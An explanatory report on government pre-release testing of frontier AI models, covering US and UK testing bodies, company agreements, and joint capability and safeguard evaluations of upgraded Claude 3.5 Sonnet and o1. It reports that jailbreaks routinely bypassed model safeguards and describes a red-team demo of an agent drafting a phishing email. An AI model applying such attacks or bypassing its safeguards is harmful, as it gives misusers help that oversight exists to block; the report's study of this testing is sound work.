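# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and how scenarios should code it

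## What early government access to AI models is, and why scenarios need to represent it

Early government access to an AI model is a government's ability to test or examine the model before its developer releases it. Specialists usually call it pre-deployment access. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public body to do this testing in autumn 2023. Companies have mostly given these bodies access voluntarily, with no law requiring it.

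Early government access matters in AI scenarios, which are structured stories about how the technology might develop and how states might respond, because it affects what officials can plausibly do. Officials who learn of a new model a month before the public does can take actions that would not be possible if they learned of it from the public announcement.

### From training to public release

A developer trains a model by running software that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model responds well to its inputs. This takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies along the way. Further training turns the raw model into a usable assistant and teaches it to refuse certain harmful requests. The model's safeguards consist of that training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use the model.

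The developer's own staff are normally the first to use a model. During this stage, called internal deployment, they may have it write code or run experiments while outsiders do not know that it exists. The developer may then give the model to selected partners, such as large customers or security firms, before releasing it to the public. After public release, the developer can still change or withdraw the model if it serves it over the internet and keeps the weights on its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights, because anyone may have downloaded a copy.

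Government testers can come in at any of these points, and how much they can still influence depends on when they do. During training, they can examine a saved copy while the model is still fairly easy to change. During internal deployment, they can look at dangers that exist before release, such as theft of the weights or a model misbehaving inside the company's own systems. Most discussion of early access is about a later point, shortly before public release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

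Once a model is released, government testers can use it like anyone else. The US testing office, which is part of the standards agency NIST, has tested Chinese models this way. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026, and the office assessed it afterwards, according to NIST's news list.

Real releases don't always follow this sequence. Some developers skip the partners, and some keep adjusting a model while outsiders test it, so the version officials examine differs slightly from the one the public receives.

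### Testing what a model can do, and what it will refuse

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), described its methods in February 2024. The simplest is a set of questions with known answers. Its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Because answering questions is very different from causing harm, the institute also had experts probe models at length (red-teaming) and tested agents, which are models that plan and act with tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, by the research lab METR, an agent was told to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from.

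The institute also wanted to measure human uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with existing tools such as internet search. This is hard because it requires a comparison group. An early cyberattack study that the institute ran with the security firm Trail of Bits relied on experts' judgment and had no group working without a model, so it could suggest uplift but not really measure it. The method is still not settled, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

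A safeguard test measures whether a determined user can get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users could immediately break the safeguards of the language models they tried by using basic prompting. More sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Those models were from 2023, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of any model today.

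Capability testers and safeguard testers need different copies of the model. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, a capability tester can't tell whether the model could have answered it. Capability testers therefore prefer a reduced-safeguard version, a copy from which the developer has removed some or all of the safeguards. Safeguard testers need the version the public will use, because that is the product they are trying to attack. A government that sees only the public version is therefore likely to underestimate a model's abilities. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists underestimation as a possible research problem for the institute. It also rules out certifying any system as "safe", because evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do.

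### The institutes and their names

The UK institute grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that the government had launched earlier in 2023. The prime minister announced the institute on October 26. Michelle Donelan, the responsible minister, described it as a more permanent form of the Taskforce in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). It opened in November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024 the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

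On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kyle said that its work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which removed bias from the institute's focus. A year earlier, the institute had been publishing experiments on biased career advice from language models.

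The American body has changed its name twice. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST during the week of the Bletchley summit. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3, 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used that name on October 12.

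The office's standing is less certain than its British counterpart's. Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, described a center that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST has, however, published guidance under the CAISSI name, including the draft on uplift. The missing publications are reports on how safely particular systems performed, which Congress began asking about in August.

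### Why "strong" and "weak" regulation will not do

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast. Planners choose a few factors that matter a great deal but that they cannot predict. They give each factor different values and write a story for each combination. For example, if AI progress can be fast or slow and regulation can be strong or weak, planners write four stories.

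Coding a country's AI regulation as "strong" or "weak" doesn't show whether its government can examine models before release. In May 2024, Britain had passed no new AI legislation, and its institute was expressly not a regulator. Most writers would code that as weak regulation, the same value they would give countries whose governments had never examined a frontier model. Yet British officials had tested one before the public could use it. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Executive Order 14409, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but the order also encourages developers to give the government early access to their models. A country could also have strong regulation, with enormous fines for harm done by AI, but no arrangement for its government to see models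 before release.

When officials get access to a model affects what they can do with it. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants. If officials have the model a month before release, they can warn the plants and help them repair the worst flaws. If they get it on release day, they have to do this while criminals can already use the model to look for the same flaws. A scenario writer who knows only whether the country's regulation was strong or weak can't tell which of these situations to describe.

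Regulation includes release rules, liability for damage, reporting duties and enforcement funding, among other things, and these can change separately. Early government access is one fairly measurable part of regulation. It is best treated as a capacity variable, which records what a state is able to do, in this case what it can learn about unreleased models. Researchers can check which copy of a model the testers had, from what date and on what terms. They can therefore code cases, which means assigning each a value using written rules clear enough that two people working separately would assign the same one.

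Coding access in detail has limits. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only some of its results, so a careful coder will sometimes have to write "unknown". Finer values also produce more scenarios. Three aspects of access with three values each already give 27 combinations, which is too many to write up, so a scenario writer has to pick the few that would change the plot.

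### Depth, timing and revocability

Depth is how much of the model and its surroundings the government can examine. Access is shallowest when the government sees only documents and deepest when it can also examine the model's internals.

Timing covers both how long before an event access begins and which event that is. A proofreader who gets a book a week before it goes to the printer can correct it, but a week before it goes on sale the copies already exist, and the most the proofreader can get is an erratum slip. For AI models, the event may be internal use, release to selected partners or public release, so "30 days early" means little unless the event is named.

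Revocability concerns who can end the access, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so. A woman who lends her neighbor a key to water her plants can ask for it back the same day, though this might be awkward and the plants might die. If she had rented him the flat, she would have to give notice and might end up in court. Either side can end early access to models, the company by no longer sending them and the government by no longer paying the people who test them.

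The three do not always occur together. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and examine it in detail. US testers therefore had deep access that no company could revoke, but they got it no earlier than anyone else.

### What access is not

Two governments could receive the same model on the same day and learn quite different amounts, depending on their skill and resources. When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the British effort, the department had one AI researcher, as Hogarth recalled in the AI Safety Institute's progress report. Even if companies had sent over their newest models that month, the government would have learned very little. The present-day AI Security Institute lists pre-deployment access among its resources, along with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. CAISSI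 gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget.

Security clearances also belong under skill. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Someone who is not allowed to know how a weapon works cannot judge whether a model has described it correctly. In the United States, this knowledge is spread across agencies. According to its official page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has the lead on unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

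Authority to delay a release is separate from access to the model. Americans are used to seeing testing and authority together. The Associated Press, for example, compares AI testing with car safety, where one federal agency runs the crash tests and also sets the standards. The UK institute has no such power. It gives developers feedback and, by its own 2024 account, is not responsible for what they then decide to release. This kind of access can still be useful, because developers do not always know what government specialists know and may change a model when they hear it. It may be worth little against a developer that means to release regardless. Early warning also helps people who have no say over the release, which is presumably why the June 2026 order extends to operators of infrastructure. Scenario writers should record access and authority separately, and should not assume that a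 government that has seen a model can stop its release.

The last distinction is between voluntary access, which a developer has no legal duty to give, and compelled access, which the law requires, with a penalty for refusal. Access is still voluntary if a company grants it because it fears a future law or hopes for government contracts. A promise to behave well is not access of either kind. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November, the Associated Press reported, the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the US institute in August 2024 were also voluntary, but they provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

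## The US memoranda with AI companies, 2024 to 2026

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with its US AI Safety Institute. A memorandum of understanding is a statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and it normally binds neither. By May 2026 the US government had early-access agreements with five companies. Over the same period the institute, which runs the tests, changed its name, lost two directors within a few months and came under closer White House control.

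### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Under each memorandum, the institute would receive major new models from the company before and after their public release. Testers who keep their access after release can check whether a promised fix works. The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK's AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The US and UK governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST mentioned the UK institute only in connection with these suggestions to the companies, so it is unclear whether British testers would also get the models.

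NIST did not publish the memoranda. Its spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. That reasonably justifies withholding some of the text. Rivals could use delivery dates to predict a company's launches, and a description of how the company transfers an unreleased model would help anyone who wanted to steal it. Withholding the entire text is harder to justify, and it leaves some basic questions without a public answer.

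NIST did not define a "major" model, so it is unclear whether the institute could expect a copy if OpenAI improved a model slightly and raised its version number by a decimal. NIST also did not say how many days before release a model had to arrive, so both six weeks before and the evening before would count as early access. It did not disclose which copy the testers would get, whether they could examine a model that the company used only internally, or how much notice either side had to give before ending the arrangement. A scenario writer can safely conclude from the 2024 announcement that early access existed, but can infer very little about its depth or timing.

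### What a company would lose by stopping

Jackson describes the memoranda as not legally binding. If so, OpenAI could have skipped the government's tests in spring 2025 to keep up with a rival's launch, for example, without being fined, and the institute could not have gone to court to obtain the model or delay its release. Some memoranda contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality, and outsiders cannot rule them out here while the texts stay secret. But NIST announced no legal duty to supply models, which would have been the most newsworthy term.

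Jackson contrasts the memoranda with SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The bill passed the legislature in the same week and carried penalties for violations. OpenAI, Meta and Google had written to California lawmakers with concerns about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement with the federal institute and wrote that it was important that such testing happen at the national level, which Jackson took as a dig at California.

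Altman's remark suggests one reason a company might keep a promise that no court will enforce. The largest developers have argued for voluntary oversight in place of legal mandates, and a developer that withdrew from a voluntary agreement would give legislators a good argument for a mandate. It would also lose the advice of government specialists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Jackson that the institute's expertise would help the company find and reduce risks before it deployed a model widely.

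Fear of public embarrassment probably puts less pressure on companies to keep their commitments than one might expect, because the public does not know what they promised. If a company gave the institute a model two days before launch, outsiders could not tell whether the company had broken its word.

The government can leave the agreements as easily as the companies can. In May 2026 its testing office still had no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. An administration that lost interest in testing could therefore have shrunk or closed the office without needing Congress to repeal a law.

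### How the agreements survived a change of administration

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the memoranda were a legacy of the Biden administration. NIST had presented them as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on developers' voluntary commitments to his White House. Trump's officials kept the agreements but changed the NIST office responsible for them.

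In the June 2025 statement that renamed the office CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" adopted "under the guise of national security". In the same statement, the Commerce Department still assigned the office to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

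CAISI would also assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It is odd for the office that tests American companies' models to also defend American technology against foreign rules, though nothing in the statement suggests that this affects the test results.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under another name. On access to models, MacKenzie's reading has held up better. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing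 as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had been expected to turn from safety to acceleration, but it continued testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Carvao's concern about public accountability looked stronger a year later, when the administration restricted what CAISI could publish.

At some point CAISI also renegotiated the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST mentioned this in a single sentence in May 2026, saying that the partnerships now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan. The administration announced that plan in July 2025, so the renegotiation must have ended after that. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms that the renegotiated agreements were those of August 2024, and Axios quoted a spokesperson who called them "ongoing". According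 to Tom's Hardware, the Action Plan directs CAISI to lead national security assessments. The new texts presumably give more space to weapons and hacking than the old ones did, but this is a guess because both versions are secret.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join

By spring 2026 officials had a new reason to want early access to models. Anthropic had at first withheld its Mythos model from the public, letting only a limited group of companies and organizations use it to look for security flaws. In late April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the risks of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments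 use.

The next day NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part, counting these three, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did not count Meta, which had attended the Bletchley Park summit.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is more informative than the 2024 announcement, though it too describes the agreements without reproducing them. Its most important disclosure is that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards to test. This is deeper access than the 2024 announcement described, but NIST did not say that developers must supply such models, or which developers do.

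The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which are rooms and computer networks open only to people with security clearances. CAISI's 2025 mandate mentioned only unclassified evaluations. The questions in a weapons test may themselves be secret, and officials cannot type secret questions into a model running on a company's ordinary servers. Classified testing therefore probably requires a copy of the model on government-approved machines, and companies may hesitate to put their weights there. NIST did not disclose whether any company had done this by May 2026.

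Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce before the institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly described the taskforce as new. It began with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, and has grown since. Access granted to a small civilian office can therefore inform much larger parts of the government, including ones that know a great deal about weapons.

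According to the same announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Scenarios should not code this total as 40 tests before release, because the preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests before release, assessments after release and other research, and NIST did not divide the total among them. CAISI may also have tested fewer than 40 models, since it may have evaluated some more than once. The announcement does establish that CAISI had tested models before the public could use them, and that some were still unreleased when NIST published the total.

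DeepLearning.AI's article also noted that the administration had not disclosed what controls, if any, it would impose on a model that did badly. NIST spoke of "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer would decide.

The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page showed an error message on the afternoon of Monday, May 11, and that the link later led to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Removing a web page does not end an agreement, and the text survives, partly because NIST had also emailed the opening as a bulletin. But anyone who codes these cases should keep copies of the documents.

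Anthropic's agreement faced a much harsher test in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, and in May two lawsuits were still open. Anthropic could have stopped sending models, or the government could have ended the arrangement, but both continued it. This is one case, and each side may have had reasons that would not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that an agreement that is easy to end on paper can be quite durable when both parties want what it provides.

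### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration carried out the executive order on frontier AI that Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the directive. Hsiao (2026) gave a similar account the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, but it appears to rest on the same reporting and so adds little confirmation.

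The reason, according to the *Journal*, was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed public report could help attackers decide which model to use and what to use it for. For example, CAISI might write that a model was poor at planning an attack but excellent at finding flaws in a certain kind of industrial software. A report on an unreleased model would also reveal a company's product before the company did, and companies might then share less.

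The dispute was partly over responsibilities, as some officials believed the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The sources expected CAISI to continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, so the directive did not take away its access.

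Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on June 26. He argued for publication because open findings help later researchers and the companies that build AI (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). As an example, he cited CAISI's published research on significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, which he said allowed American businesses to avoid them. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and asked only that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

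Budd's example is a good one, but it does not address the administration's worry. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek models and look for their flaws, and a public warning mostly helped potential customers. A report on the hacking skills of an unreleased American model could help attackers more, and it could be published after the model's release instead. A sensible rule might treat the two cases differently, and the administration may have done so, since NIST's news list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model released a week after the *Journal*'s story.

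The reports had still not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press. Officials with access may have learned as much as before, but outsiders lost one of the few ways to check that the agreements were working. Before the pause, a gap in the published reports might have shown that a company had begun sending its models late or had stopped sending the copies with reduced safeguards.

### Who supervises the testers

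The White House was reportedly involved in running the center before the June directive. Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported on October 12 that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with the Commerce Department about six months earlier, or around April. This account comes from one unnamed senior official at the department. If it is right, Cairncross was already involved in running CAISI when he helped stop its reports.

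The center also began to lose directors in April. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up equity in Anthropic to take the post, but held it for only four days. The *Washington Post* reported that Burns's ties to Anthropic had worried White House officials, according to Tom's Hardware. The next director, Chris Fall, approved the May agreements and resigned in July. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Raman still held both jobs in November.

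The order renaming CAISI as CAISSI came at a September gathering of technology executives who were there to endorse the voluntary safety pact (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed from a government-wide change of vocabulary, and it is weak evidence of any change in what the center does.

The reporting lines matter more. According to the October account, the three officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This argument has some merit. If a test shows that a new model can break into power stations, the result has to reach people who can warn the operators, and passing it through several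 layers of a department that deals mainly with trade could slow it down.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials told its reporter that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two news reports rely on different unnamed sources and agree on the direction of the change, but not on how formal it was. An informal reporting line is harder to code than a transfer because no published document shows who may give the testers instructions or who sees their findings first.

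Critics told the Associated Press that the change could politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that someone might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. None of the critics cited an altered finding, though one would have been hard to spot because the reports were no longer public.

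The testers were not fully independent before. The center has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, and Lutnick had already rewritten its mission once. But it was part of NIST, an agency with a long history of technical measurement and little stake in whether a particular company does well. Officials who work directly for Kratsios and Cairncross are closer to people who negotiate with the same companies over contracts, exports and regulation, and who may have reasons to want a particular test result.

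This could also affect what the companies are willing to share. A company in a dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was in the spring, may hesitate to give the president's staff a copy of a model without safeguards. Another company might cooperate more readily because its results would reach people whose favor it wants. Either reaction would change the government's access even if the agreements stayed the same.

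Some people told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could help the center, since being closer to Trump could bring it prominence and perhaps money, which it needs. Those gains were uncertain because the White House staff was itself changing. Susie Wiles, who had directed AI policy across the agencies as chief of staff, no longer held that post by the time The Information published *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from a council of science advisers.

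## What joint US and UK testing did and found

Within about three months of signing the memoranda of August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each let government testers examine an unreleased model. The American and British AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. They gave each developer their initial findings before release. The results became public on November 19 for Sonnet and on December 18 for o1.

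The developers disclosed little in the meantime. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* has one sentence on the joint test. OpenAI (2024) said in its system card, the safety document released with o1, that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but left out their results.

### Who tested what

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the Sonnet test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test covered all of these except safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests in each area and helped each other with methods and interpretation.

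US AISI mostly used public benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run. Its cyber test was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In biology it used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and in AI development it used nine tasks that required a model to improve another machine-learning system. UK AISI relied more on tasks that outsiders had not seen, including 32 of its 47 cyber challenges. The answers to a public challenge may have been in a model's training data, so private tasks are a useful check, but outsiders cannot rerun them.

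UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times, so all the published biology results come from the US side. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber work, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

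Most of the cyber and software tests ran the model as an agent. The institute's software sent the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model replied with a command, the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output, and the model chose its next command. In a cyber challenge, this continued until the agent found a "flag", a string of characters hidden in the target system, or ran out of turns. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt. Both institutes gave a model ten attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is sensible for hacking because an attacker can usually see that a break-in has failed and try again.

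The institutes also ran the same tests on models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and then compared o1 with all four. If a new model can do no more than models that criminals have been able to use for months, its release probably adds little danger. This reasoning depends on the test being equally fair to every model, and the o1 test probably was not.

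### The main results

The table shows each model's score beside that of the best reference model in the same test.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference | o1 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
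| Improving machine-learning systems | US AISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small. On the public cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14. The clearest advance in either test came from o1, which solved 18. It solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

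Even so, both models were far from the best human hackers. In the original competitions, the first human team to solve each challenge needed more than 75 minutes on 16 of them. No model in either test solved any of those 16.

UK AISI rated its tasks by the skill a person would need to complete them. The levels include technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional security experience. The scale goes up to a well-resourced state, but no task reached state level, and only two tasks in the o1 test reached expert level. The tests could therefore have shown that a model was a competent apprentice, but not that it matched a state's hackers.

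The institutes published two different apprentice scores for o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave 46%, the same as the best reference model, in the findings at the start of the technical report's cyber section. They gave 36% in the results section, which matches NIST's web summary. The lower figure is more likely to be right, and the higher one looks like an accidental copy of the reference model's score. But 36% doesn't fit the 13 tasks mentioned in the results section, since solving five would give 38%. UK AISI may have calculated the average in a way it did not describe. On either score, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet at this level.

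Scores from the two reports are not comparable. The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the first test and a reference model in the second. Its average for improving machine-learning systems fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one. Its apprentice score rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13. The model had the same name and release date both times, so these differences reflect the test setup and chance. Comparing Sonnet's 57% in the first report with o1's 48% in the second would wrongly suggest that o1 was clearly worse.

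In biology, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of questions. But when US AISI gave it software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. With similar tools, o1 came close to the experts on those questions. o1 matched the experts on 33 questions about complex cloning procedures, but only when US AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 tries. US AISI remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk because it had no studies of whether such a model helps people do laboratory work.

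### Why a short window understates ability

The institutes wrote that they had each model for a "limited period" but did not say how long. The length matters because of the procedure they described.

For o1, staff first ran tests on practice tasks and reviewed the results manually, looking for problems that might be lowering the model's scores. They fixed the instructions and test environments, then ran the full set of tests, which showed that some problems remained. They used the practice tasks to make further fixes, ran the full set again, and wrote up the second set of results.

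The repairs mattered because many of the faults were unrelated to the skill being tested. In the Sonnet test, US AISI and UK AISI described a programming tool that kept timing out and a target computer's name that the agent was not handling properly. UK AISI noticed these faults only after the full run, and fixing them raised performance. In other attempts, the agent found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. Staff found those attempts by hand and counted them as correct. If the testing period had ended a few days earlier, some of these faults might have been recorded as model failures.

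Users have no such deadline, so after release many thousands of them can spend months finding better instructions and tools for a model. The institutes expected them to find techniques that the tests had missed. The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person, whereas a well-funded attacker could pay for more attempts. UK AISI tried only one agent design when it tested o1 on cyber tasks, and concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities.

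A message limit that is high enough for one model can also be too low for the next. Sonnet's success rate was less than one percentage point lower when US AISI counted only the challenges it solved within 50 messages, which suggested that the full limit of 100 was enough for Sonnet. But o1 continued to solve challenges after the other models had mostly leveled off, so the same limit may have kept it from solving more.

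Some failures were not due to haste. UK AISI had a person help Sonnet with three cyber tasks it had failed, and Sonnet still failed all three, even though the tester supplied the right strategy and an outline of the code for one of them. Other features of the tests may have made models look better than they were. Some public challenges may have been in the training data, and multiple-choice questions let a model succeed by eliminating wrong answers. When US AISI removed the answer choices from some of the DNA questions, o1 generally did worse, though the marking was strict enough to count 380 as wrong when the answer was 379.

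A longer window would not have fixed those problems, but it would have given staff more time to make repairs and try other methods. The developer decides when to hand over the model, and so affects how much of the model's ability the government finds.

### Which version of o1 the testers had

The institutes tested a version of OpenAI's o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. That probably suited the capability tests, but it would have made a safeguard test nearly useless, which may be why the institutes did not run one.

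The copy also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their instructions and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. These problems may help explain why, in a group of tasks that required working with unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, the earlier model in the same series. The institutes did not say what caused the gap, but it would be surprising if o1 were that much worse at reasoning.

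Faulty tool use probably lowered o1's scores, which weakens the comparison with models that were already public. NIST's summary described o1 as largely on par with those models, apart from cryptography, but the problem makes that result less reassuring. The Sonnet test instead favored the two Sonnet models, because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for them. They did this to reduce the chance of missing a large increase in dangerous ability.

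The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. There was also no pass mark, so a scenario writer should not say that o1 "passed" a government test.

### Safeguards, and the repairs of 2025

The safeguard test of the upgraded Sonnet had a much clearer result. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. UK AISI also used some of its own and got past them routinely. Some attacks that worked on the previous Sonnet worked unchanged on the new one. The institutes noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses and that a company can also prevent misuse with safeguards outside the model. They did not test those outside safeguards.

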